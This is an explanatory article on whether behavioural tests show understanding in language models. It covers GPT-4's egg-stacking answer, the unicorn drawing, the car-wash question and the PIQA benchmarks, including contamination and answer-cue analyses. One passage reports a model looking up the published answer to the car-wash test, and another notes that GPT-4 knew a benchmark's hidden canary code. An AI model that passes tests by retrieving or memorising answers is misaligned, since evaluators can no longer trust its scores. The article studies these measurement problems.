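# Behavioural tests of understanding in language models: physical-reasoning tasks and what they show about internal representation

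## The stacking question and the inference drawn from it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it answers a question by producing one piece of text after another. A behavioural test of understanding judges the model's answers without examining the computation behind them. Many of these tests concern everyday physics, such as what will fall, what will break, and what can rest on what. People find such questions easy because they have handled objects since childhood. A model that has only received text has no such experience, so a good answer can suggest that it has worked out something about the physical world and has some internal representation of the objects it writes about. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether answers can support that conclusion.

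### The test and its reception

One of the best-known examples dates from 2022, when Microsoft researchers with early access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work, compared two answers in This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio episode about the tests. The answer from ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, was to put the bottle on a flat surface, balance the nail on the bottle and place the eggs on the nail. GPT-4's answer was to lay the book flat on a table or the floor, arrange the eggs on it in a 3-by-3 square with some space between them to spread the weight, and then add the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point upwards on the bottle cap. The Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times report,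 gives more of the wording, including a warning not to crack the eggs and an instruction to place the laptop with its screen facing down and its keyboard facing up, so that it would form a flat, rigid platform for the next layer.

The Microsoft team deliberately chose an odd question. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a vast quantity of text without telling the team what was in it, and that text might have included any ordinary puzzle along with its answer. In a podcast interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck explained that this made the usual benchmarks useless. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.) One large benchmark from Google contained a hidden code meant to show whether a model had seen the material, and GPT-4 knew the code. Bubeck therefore preferred creative questions that nobody could find by searching. He told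 This American Life that the stacking question was one of these, saying "this is not online," but he could judge only what was on the web because the team could not search the training text.

In March 2023 the fourteen researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper in which the stacking question was one item among many. They credited GPT-4 with a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts and skills. Some of them were more cautious in conversation. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, would still not say that the model truly understands, and Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, told the newspaper that its behaviours were not always consistent.

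Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies turning the research format into publicity, and pointed out that its introduction described the approach as subjective and informal. *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (Siebel School, 2023) quotes Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois, who found "some interesting phenomena" in the paper followed by "over-the-top claims". The Khaleej Times noted that outsiders could not check the results because Microsoft had tested an early version of the system that differed from the one on sale. The psychologist Alison Gopnik accepted that the system was powerful, but thought it unclear whether anything like human reasoning or common sense had produced the text. Better access and stricter scoring would not resolve her doubt, because even a good answer might not be evidence of such reasoning.

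### How a language model produces an answer

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how language models are trained. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, had about 175 billion of them. In each round of training, the network receives text with the last word missing. It turns the words into lists of numbers, transforms these layer by layer, and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a word such as "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then compares the output with the actual next word and calculates how to change the weights to make that word more probable. Developers repeat this over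 enormous numbers of web pages, books and transcripts. They then train the network further on conversations and instructions, partly by having human workers choose the best of several responses.

The model answers a question by repeatedly processing the text so far, selecting a likely next word (often a fragment of a word, called a token), and adding it to the text. When GPT-4 came to place the laptop, its input therefore included its own sentences about the book and the eggs. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that this has a drawback, because once the model has written a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the context and the model goes on to produce text justifying it.

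This now needs two qualifications. First, a model that outputs one word at a time can still plan further ahead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers found activity for candidate rhyme words before the model had begun the line that was to end in one of them. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a different line. Second, many newer systems, unlike GPT-4 in 2022, write out long working before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these "reasoning" systems generate and compare several answers in that working, which makes them much better at hard problems.

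Both sides of the dispute argue from the training procedure. Sceptics say that a device for predicting the next word is only continuing sentences. Believers reply that a network could not reliably predict sentences about eggs without some grasp of what eggs are, so training must have produced one. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) weakens both arguments by distinguishing the task a network performs from the algorithm it uses. Many different algorithms could predict the next word, from retrieving memorised strings to calculating with a model of the situation, and knowing the training objective is not enough to tell which of them a particular network has acquired.

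### From one answer to an inner model

Ronen Eldan, a mathematician in the Microsoft group, at first believed that language models had the right words for many contexts but no understanding of them. On This American Life, he compared this to a remark his wife, a psychologist, made when they met a mathematics professor on a walk in Tel Aviv. The professor mentioned his current research in technical terms, and she said he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up at home. She happened to be exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician.

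The professor had jumped from one correct sentence to a trained mind. The reasoning from GPT-4's stack to a grasp of physics makes the same jump, and it has four steps:

1. This answer is right.
2. The model would also answer similar questions rightly.
3. The model has a general ability to work out how objects can support one another.
4. That ability rests on an internal representation of shape, weight and support.

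Bubeck called it "absolutely the right answer", but judging it right requires a standard, because the question has no single solution and some stacks are more stable than others. Eggs roll, and the stack, as described in the answer Bubeck read out, depends a good deal on the builder's care. A reader who pictures it may fill in missing details from their own knowledge of eggs and then credit the model with that knowledge.

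Inferring that the model can answer similar questions assumes that its answer is typical of what it would produce, which one answer can hardly establish. It also assumes some agreement about which questions count as similar. A person who can stack these five kinds of object can stack five others, even when the request is reworded, but the same may not be true of a model. The Yale Review describes current systems as "jagged" because they may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with another that a human reader would call equivalent.

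Even if the model does well on a whole series of stacking questions, inferring a general ability requires assuming that it succeeds because of the facts that make the answers right. It might instead be following a heuristic, a rule that uses some cue correlated with the right answer. An article in The Yale Review describes a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but relied partly on the rulers that doctors often included in photographs of malignant lesions. For stacking, the rule "flat things low, pointed things high" would produce passable towers from many household objects without regard to weight or breakage, and a model following it would get full marks on a test that used only such objects.

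The final step is to infer how the model does something from the fact that it can do it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a framework for judging such claims and criticises the inference from the quality of a system's output to a cognitive competence. Its central objection is underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Systems whose internal organisation has little in common can match each other's outputs. The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example, an imagined machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies.

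When people judge another person's answer, they take all four steps at once and are seldom wrong. Anyone who explains how to stack eggs under a laptop has almost certainly handled both, and has not memorised a large part of the internet. The inference is strong because it relies on this background knowledge of how humans come by their answers, which is missing when the answer comes from a network.

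### What counts as an internal representation

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost any state between a network's input and its output. In that sense, the last step of the chain would be true of every network and therefore uninformative. Yetman proposes a stricter meaning, taken from cognitive science, in which a representation is a stand-in that a system uses to deal with some feature of its surroundings or input. Yetman holds that four conditions are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature, and leaves open whether each is necessary.

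- *Information*: the state carries information about the feature.
- *Exploitability*: the system is able to use that information.
- *Behaviour*: its use of the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- *Role*: the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Take the fragility of eggs as the feature, and as the state some pattern of activity in GPT-4's middle layers after it has read the words "nine eggs". Information here means mutual information. For two variables X and Y it is

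I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once one knows Y. Imagine a set of stacking questions in which half the objects are fragile. Fragility then has an entropy of 1 bit. If the pattern takes one of two forms, and the form matches the object's fragility nine times in ten, the remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the pattern carries about 0.53 bits of information about fragility. Yetman's condition asks only for a value above zero.

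That standard is easy to meet, because the word "eggs" in the question already correlates with fragility, so even a state that only registers the word will meet it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, guard against a similar triviality by counting an inner model as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same content directly from the input.

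Exploitability is a stricter requirement. In Yetman's example, someone who can navigate with a map of Toronto can exploit its information about the streets, while someone who can only use it to mop up spilled milk cannot. In the network, the later layers must be able to make the text depend on the pattern in a way that fits the pattern's content, so that changing it from "fragile" to "sturdy" would produce a different and suitable stack. Researchers look for such states with probes (simple predictors trained on a network's internal activity) and interventions (deliberate changes to that activity).

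Behaviour is robust if it persists through small changes in circumstances. If GPT-4's behaviour is robust, it should still protect the eggs when there are twelve of them, when a tray replaces the laptop, or when the nail comes first in the list. Robust behaviour need not be successful. A driver who always holds the map the wrong way round still has a map, but will get lost in a consistent way. Similarly, a model could represent fragility and still build bad stacks. Yetman sets no universal limit on how much variation a behaviour must survive, because that depends on the task one wants to explain.

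The role condition excludes correlations that play no part in behaviour. A printed map carries information about which ink the factory had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does with ink depends on the map. A pattern of activity for eggs will likewise correlate with hens, breakfast and Easter. It represents fragility for GPT-4 only if it is part of what makes the model spread the eggs out and warn against cracking them. The published answer is one instance of behaviour related to fragility, and it does not directly show the state, what the later layers can do with it, or its place in the mechanism.

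### Three claims in the word "understands"

"It understands how to stack eggs" may mean only that the model reliably gets such tasks right. Eldan's eventual view was close to this. After calling GPT-4 an intellectual being by his own standards, he told This American Life that perhaps he did not want to call it intelligent, but that it could accomplish what an intelligent human being can. A claim about reliable success reaches only the second step of the chain, and behavioural tests can support it directly if they are numerous and varied enough.

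A stronger claim is that the language model contains a world model, an internal representation of the states of a situation and how they change, which it can use to work out answers. For the stack, this would cover what rests on what, how much weight each egg bears, and what would happen if an egg gave way. Li and colleagues use a simple example to show why success at a task does not guarantee a world model. A programmer could perfectly predict every board position in tic-tac-toe with a table of move sequences, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

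Their own definition concerns the inside of the network. Let w be the real arrangement of objects, α the process that turns it into text, and f₁ the first part of the network's computation. Let g be a simple function that reads something off the resulting activity, and φ a function that simplifies the world directly, for example into a list of which object lies on which. The network contains a world model if

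g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

which means that reading the network's activity gives the same simplified picture as looking at the objects. Li and colleagues require only that the network represent the present state. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, include the rules by which states change, and stacking calls for this wider definition, because whether a tower is stable depends on what it will do next.

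Gupta and Pruthi then argue that even a world model can fall short of human understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a network of dominoes that computes whether a number is prime. When 641 is entered, one domino never falls. Someone who tracked every domino perfectly could say that none of that domino's neighbours fell either, and could trace this back to the start. But the explanation that matters is that 641 is prime, and a record of which dominoes stand and which have fallen doesn't include that fact. One could reply that a richer world model might include primality as a further state, but Gupta and Pruthi think this saves the framework only by making it hard to refute. They do not define understanding or deny that AI systems may achieve it.

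Other philosophers and linguists argue that language models lack understanding because they have no contact with the world. Van Duijn and colleagues retell a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander needs help against a bear. Defenders of language models reply that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that text contains many of these relations. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

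Asking the model to explain itself does not decide between these claims. GPT-4 first unsettled Lee by justifying its answer to a biology question with a correct chain of reasons, repeatedly using the word "because". But the same word-by-word process produced both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation is one more piece of behaviour to account for.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Yetman illustrates how loosely the two are connected with a driver called Maha, who must collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. If she doesn't arrive, she may have had no map, or she may have had a perfect one but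 run into roadworks.

A language model can fail a test even when it has the capability being tested. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model with no training in conversation may be unable to reply in the format a test demands, yet still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical defence of taking the mental capacities of language models seriously, lists extra task demands, limits on computation and interference between mechanisms as further reasons why performance may fall below competence. It concludes that a single failure rarely rules out a capability.

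Without a limit, this defence could excuse any failure, so the paper accepts it only when the proposed explanation is better than the hypothesis that the model lacks the capability. ChatGPT, for example, put the eggs on a nail. A defender could say that writing the bottle first and the nail second left no good place for the eggs, and that the model could not go back because it generates text word by word. That would be a failure of performance. One can test this explanation by supplying the opening "Place the book flat on the table" and letting the model continue. If it still puts the eggs on the nail, the bad opening does not explain the failure.

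## How much a single question can show

A good answer is evidence of an inner model of the physics only if a language model without one would probably have answered worse. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio. Let R be the hypothesis that a language model represents the physics of stacking. The ratio for a right answer is

LR = P(right | R) / P(right | not R),

which is the probability of a right answer if the model represents the physics, divided by the probability if it does not. Multiplying the odds one gave R beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards. If the ratio is 1, the answer is no evidence at all, however impressive it looks.

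### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that GPT-4 represents the physics. They guess that a model that represents the physics would answer the stacking question well nine times in ten, and a model that doesn't would do so three times in ten. (All these numbers are invented.) A good answer is then three times as likely from the first model as from the second (0.9 / 0.3 = 3), so seeing one raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

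For a wrong answer, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, which would cut the 20% to about 3%. This large drop assumes that a model with the physics rarely answers badly. If such a model answered well only half the time, perhaps because odd requests confuse it, the ratio would be 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.7, and a wrong answer would lower the 20% only to about 15%.

The 0.3 is the hardest number to estimate, because it adds up every way of being right without the physics:

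P(right | not R) = Σ P(route | not R) × P(right | route).

A model could give a good answer without understanding the physics, for example by remembering a similar answer, by following a rule such as "flat things low, pointed things high", or by luck. People who were amazed by GPT-4's stack in effect assumed that the combined probability of these alternatives was close to zero. A sceptic can agree with them about every detail of the answer and still think that probability is large.

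Asking more questions may add no evidence if a model without the physics can answer them all with the same rule. Ten right answers with a ratio of 3 each multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, only if getting one question right makes such a model no more likely to get the next one right. Suppose instead that three in ten models without the physics have picked up the flat-things-low rule, which happens to work for all ten questions, and that the other seven fail them all. The probability of ten right answers without the physics is then 0.3, the same as for one. If a model with the physics gets all ten right with probability 0.9, the ratio for the ten questions together is still 3.

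A correct answer is much stronger evidence when the question is one on which the rule fails. If a model is asked to stack a flat box of meringues and a full bucket of sand, the rule wrongly puts the meringues underneath. If only one in twenty of the rule-following models gets this right, against nine in ten of those that represent the physics, the likelihood ratio is 18, and a correct answer raises the probability from 43% to 93%.

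### Weak points of an informal test

The odd choice of objects makes it unlikely that GPT-4 copied its answer, but a newly worded question can still have a familiar structure. People often write about packing groceries, loading vans and filling shelves, and they give much the same advice, which is to put something wide and rigid at the bottom, spread the weight over anything fragile, and put small things on top. A network could learn that pattern from text and apply it to five objects that had never appeared together. People would disagree about whether to call this a modest grasp of physics or a heuristic, and an unusual list of objects cannot settle the question.

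The team could not search the training text, so it could only guess the probability of a right answer from memory, which is the denominator of the ratio.

Selective reporting can greatly reduce the ratio. Suppose a tester tries five unrelated questions and publishes only the best answer. If a model without the physics has the invented 0.3 chance of answering each question well, it will give at least one good answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. A model with the physics almost certainly will too, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.2. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally pass on answers that surprised them. A reader of one striking transcript usually doesn't know how many dull ones came before it. The same applies to the blunders people post online to make fun of chatbots.

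Finally, nobody tested the answer by setting nine eggs on a book and lowering a laptop onto them. Bubeck judged it by reading it, so calling it right meant that it sounded right to an intelligent reader. Training on human writing and human preferences should make a model good at writing answers that sound right, whether or not it represents any physics.

### The unicorn with its horn removed

Another Microsoft test avoided part of this problem because its output was a program the testers could run. Bubeck told This American Life that he wondered whether GPT-4, which he understood to have learned only from text, could draw. He asked it for a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language he said he chose because it was obscure and ill suited to pictures. The code drew a crude figure with an oval body and head, four rectangular legs, small square hooves, a mane and a yellow triangular horn.

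Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere, so the researchers edited the code to delete the horn and turn the animal to face the other way. They gave the edited code to a new session of GPT-4, told it that this was code for a unicorn without a horn, and asked it to add one, which it did, placing the horn on the head.

This follow-up is better evidence than the original drawing. A model reciting memorized code would probably have put the horn where it was in the memorized drawing, which was the wrong end of the animal after the reversal. To get it right, GPT-4 had to use the coordinates it was given. But a rule such as "put the triangle above the smaller oval" would also have worked, and that requires much less than knowing what a unicorn looks like. A horse with its head lowered to graze, or one drawn with a head larger than its body, would have tested that rule.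 The researchers were right to identify a simple explanation and change the question so that it predicted a different result, but they did this for only one explanation and one drawing.

### The car-wash question

Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the best-known recent failure to a post on the social network Mastodon. In February 2026 a user called Kevin told the chatbots Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, but he should drive because the car has to be at the car wash. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, many of them about language models' inability to infer what people leave unsaid.

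Other people copied the question into their own chatbots and shared screenshots. Felix Wunderlich works at Opper, which gives developers access to many models through one service. In *About the AI Roundtable*, Wunderlich complains that the screenshots were unmethodical, since users' stored memories and settings might have affected the answers and people running the same test got different results. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, also by Wunderlich, describes a more careful version. Each model received the original question with no other instructions, and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning.

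On a single run, 11 models correctly chose to drive and 42 chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and the other 15 varied. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar, which had been right on the single run, was wrong all ten times. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 had been wrong on the single run but was now right six times. One answer from any of these three models could have been used to argue either that it could solve the problem or that it couldn't.

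Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. By the usual 95% standard, a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, and one that succeeds in all ten could have a rate as low as 74%.

A test that recorded only the choice would have credited Sonar with understanding that the car has to be at the wash, and would have missed how close Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to that point. Sonar's correct answer argued that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them uses energy, so driving 50 metres pollutes less. Its answers on the ten later runs gave the same argument but concluded that one should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still recommended walking.

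Some people objected that humans would fail the question too, so Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich says that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's score is how often one respondent was right when asked the same question repeatedly, while the human figure is the share of a crowd that was right. The human result is more useful as a warning against reading too much into a wrong answer. Some 2,850 people chose to walk, and hardly anyone would infer that they think a car wash can clean a car that isn't there. They were probably answering quickly and took it for a question about distance.

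### From 0% to 100% with different instructions

Wunderlich concluded that the 33 models that were always wrong had learned to associate short distances with walking, and that the right answer was not accessible to them. Jo's experiments contradict this conclusion for at least one of the 33, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo used a distance of 100 metres, changed only the standing instructions that the model received before the question, and ran each version 20 times.

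| Instructions before the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

STAR is a formula for answering job interview questions. Here it required the model to state the situation, task, action and result in that order, and it supplied no information about cars. Jo found that in all 17 successes with the role and STAR alone, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, which made it easy to conclude that the person should drive. In the three failures, the model had described the task in terms of the person.

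The model was wrong 14 times out of 20 even though Jo's user profile placed a Honda Civic in the driveway and its owner at home. This helps rule out the explanation that the question was unclear because the car could already have been at the car wash.

Sonnet 4.5 could use the fact that the car has to be there, so its initial 0% does not show that it lacked this fact. But it scored 85% after being told to state the task, which did much to draw its attention to the requirement, so that score does not show that it would notice the requirement unaided. The two scores measure different abilities, and the 0% matters more to someone who wants a model to catch problems they haven't thought of themselves.

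Jo's first scoring program also failed. It searched for the words "walk" and "drive", found both in nearly every response, and marked them all as ambiguous, which gave a pass rate of 0% in every condition. Jo replaced the word search with patterns that identified which option the response recommended. Without that correction, the experiment would have seemed to show that no instructions helped.

Changing the prompt can also lower accuracy. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials when given the short STAR instructions. Jo then placed the same STAR steps inside the instructions of a real interview-coaching product, which ran to more than 60 lines and included advice to lead with specifics. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six with another. One response opened with "Short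 answer: Walk." and then correctly analysed why the car had to be there. Jo argues that the surrounding advice made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. These are small experiments by one researcher on two models from one company, but large samples aren't needed to detect a difference between 0% and 100%.

### How newer models answer it

Opper now runs a web page where several models answer a user's question. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all chose driving. Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash* shows that by July, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all did too. Each model answered only once, but this is a marked change from February.

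By then, however, the question was famous. Claude Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question". It may have recognised the puzzle, or it may have worked out that a question that looked so easy was probably a trap. In another session, from June, Opper recorded a model looking up the answer, citing the published test and naming Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 as models that pass it.

New questions of the same type are therefore more informative. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 of them with the help of language models. Each describes a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water, and includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. To pass, a model has to say that the plan cannot work and decline to proceed with it. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5,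 which got the original question right in May, passed 45.5% of the time, and on another 21.7% of the questions it noticed the problem but carried on.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores exaggerate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because they kept the questions that a strong model had got wrong while they were building the test. They did not test any of the four models from July. Still, GPT-5.5's results show that a model can pass the well-known question and fail many similar ones. Controlled versions such as those in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) go further by varying the distance and the purpose of the trip separately.

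### Marcus and Alexander on what a fixed failure shows

Most models failed the car-wash question at first, but less than half a year later the leading ones answered it easily. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander have debated since 2022 what such improvements imply.

Marcus had published a list of questions that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, got wrong. Given a text in which two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus took such failures as a sign that it was time to invest in other approaches to AI. In *My Bet*, Alexander put nine of the failed questions to a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marked them. It also scored four and a half out of six on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander described a cycle in which critics say that some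 task requires true intelligence, a bigger model does the task, and the critics find a harder one. He added that none of this proved Marcus wrong.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the answers had improved. But he replied that the general kind of failure mattered more than the specific examples, and he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could still produce it easily. The developers kept their training text secret and might have added the published examples to it, though Alexander had tried to guard against this by testing a similar question alongside each of the GPT-2 ones. Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions the old model got wrong, so he could not have found any that only the new model got wrong.

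Davis's objection is stronger than it looks because a model's outputs are partly random. If a model answers each question correctly half the time and is retested only on the questions it got wrong, it will appear to have fixed about half of them without having changed. GLM-4.7 did something like this in the car-wash survey.

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. The system would make ten images of each scene, and only one had to be correct. These terms were generous, since a system that drew a scene correctly one time in five would still pass it 89% of the time. The best system at the start scored 0 out of 5. Three months later Alexander declared victory, but professional graders credited the system with only one scene. In January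 2024 they credited a newer system with two. In June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five correctly on the first try, and the judge of the bet agreed that Alexander had won.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that it showed mastery of how parts combine into wholes. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. His best argument is that a prompt discussed in public for three years can enter the training data, and that even if it hasn't, the answer could come from many mechanisms. He credits the second point to the psychologist John R. Anderson, who made it about human minds in the 1970s.

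Alexander's best argument is that matching patterns and understanding differ only in degree. In an earlier reply to Marcus, he reported asking a five-year-old the questions used to test GPT-3. The child got 73% right and the model got 63%. He wrote that the child was doing what adults do, only less well, and was not missing some separate faculty for modelling the world. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* applies this argument to image generators, which he thinks moved from shallow patterns to deeper ones. He admits that GPT-4o still failed when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven all at once, and compares this to a person trying to hold too much in mind. If he is right, the likelihood ratio at the start of this section is too simple, because it allows for only two cases, that a model represents the physics or that it doesn't.

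Each side is right about a different claim. If a critic says that networks trained in this way can never do some task, a later network that does it proves the critic wrong, however it does it. Alexander has a good record of predicting that later networks will succeed at such tasks. But success on published questions is weak evidence that the later network has a model of the world, because a network without one would probably also succeed once the questions had been published.

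Marcus's own method has the opposite weakness, because a tester who can try as many questions as they like will find failures in any system that makes some errors. If a system gets 2% of questions wrong, a tester who asks 200 has about a 98% chance of finding at least one failure and would find four on average. To estimate how common the failures are, a tester has to choose new questions by a rule fixed in advance and report every result.

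In 2022 Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. Marcus predicted in 2025 that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Both predictions could be right, since a model can beat a ten-year-old on average and still fail on questions that an expert has spent an hour looking for.

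## Benchmarks of physical common sense

A benchmark avoids several weaknesses of a single question. Its makers write the questions and the answer key before any model replies, so nobody can publish only the most striking answer or decide afterwards what counts as right. It also has enough questions to estimate a model's accuracy reliably. A model that gets 86.4% of 1,838 questions right would very probably score within two percentage points of that on more questions of the same kind.

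To interpret a score, one also needs to know what blind guessing would achieve. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the share of answers it knows is

k = (s − c) / (1 − c),

where s is its score and c is the chance level. On a test with two options per question, a score of 77% means that the model knows about 54% of the answers. Most benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the score people get on the same questions. A human score far below 100% may mean that the questions are hard, or that the key is unreliable.

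A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. If the rule "flat things low, pointed things high" answered all of a thousand stacking questions, the scores would precisely measure knowledge of that rule rather than physical common sense.

### Choosing between two written solutions

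PIQA, short for Physical Interaction: Question Answering, is the best-known text benchmark of everyday physics. It has over 16,000 questions for training models and about 5,000 for testing them. Each question gives a goal and two solutions, only one of which is right. For example, the two solutions for making an outdoor pillow are to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a trash bag.

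*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical common sense because people rarely write down what everyone knows, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. A model trained only on text might therefore never learn it. The researchers showed paid writers pages from a website of craft and repair instructions, and asked them for a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that fails. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. The researchers then trained the language model BERT on 5,000 of the questions, and used its internal features to discard other questions whose answers were too easy to predict from style.

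Random guessing scores 50% on PIQA. In 2019 people scored 94.9%, and the best model, RoBERTa, scored 77.1% after fine-tuning on the training questions. RoBERTa got 90% right when the solutions differed by the word "spoon" and 75% when they differed by "water", which has many more uses. It did no better than chance when they differed by "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". Bisk and colleagues expected that later models might match people by training heavily on similar material, but wrote that this was "not the point".

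Scores have since risen. Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer, scores 86.4%. *Global PIQA* (2025) describes a multilingual successor now used to test the largest models. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions for it in 141 language varieties. One part has 100 two-choice questions per language, and more than half of these concern local foods, customs or objects. A separate part has 103 four-choice questions translated into 131 language varieties, so random guessing would score about 25%. The closed systems tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of the closed systems averaged over 90% on both parts.

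The averages conceal some very low scores. The best result on the translated questions was 33% in Ekpeye and 37% in Idoma, both spoken in Nigeria. The questions were the same ones that models answered well in other languages, so the models did not lack the physical facts. They probably could not read the questions well enough to use them. In Lingala, the best model got 92% on the translated questions but only 72% on those that Lingala speakers had written themselves, which suggests that it could read the language but knew less about life where people speak it. (The locally written questions also vary in difficulty, so the 20-point gap is only a rough guide.)

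The organisers had asked for questions about the physical properties of objects, but so many contributions covered other subjects that they widened the topic to common sense in general. The 90% score therefore partly reflects knowledge of subjects such as festivals and recipes.

### Contamination, answer cues and faulty keys

Contamination is the most obvious of the other factors that can affect a PIQA score. It means that a model's training text contained the test questions or something very like them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, flagged 29% of the PIQA questions as possibly contaminated. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the unflagged questions than on the whole set. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, put contamination at 55% and estimated that it had raised the Llama 3 models' PIQA scores by about 8 points.

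These estimates come from searching the training text for word sequences that also occur in the questions. The Llama team looked for matches eight tokens long. Such a search can mistake a common phrase for a copied question. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), a similar search flagged 942 of 1,838 PIQA questions, but the goal and the solution both matched training text in only 93 of them. The clean questions may also be harder than the rest, and the model would then score lower on them even if it had memorised nothing.

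Cues in the answers are a problem even when a model has never seen the test. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B the possible answers without the question, and then with meaningless Latin filler instead of the question. They did this for four tests of common sense: PIQA, the English part of Global PIQA, HellaSwag (choosing which of four endings best continues a passage), and Winogrande (which has single-word answers).

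| Benchmark | Chance | With question | No question | Latin filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

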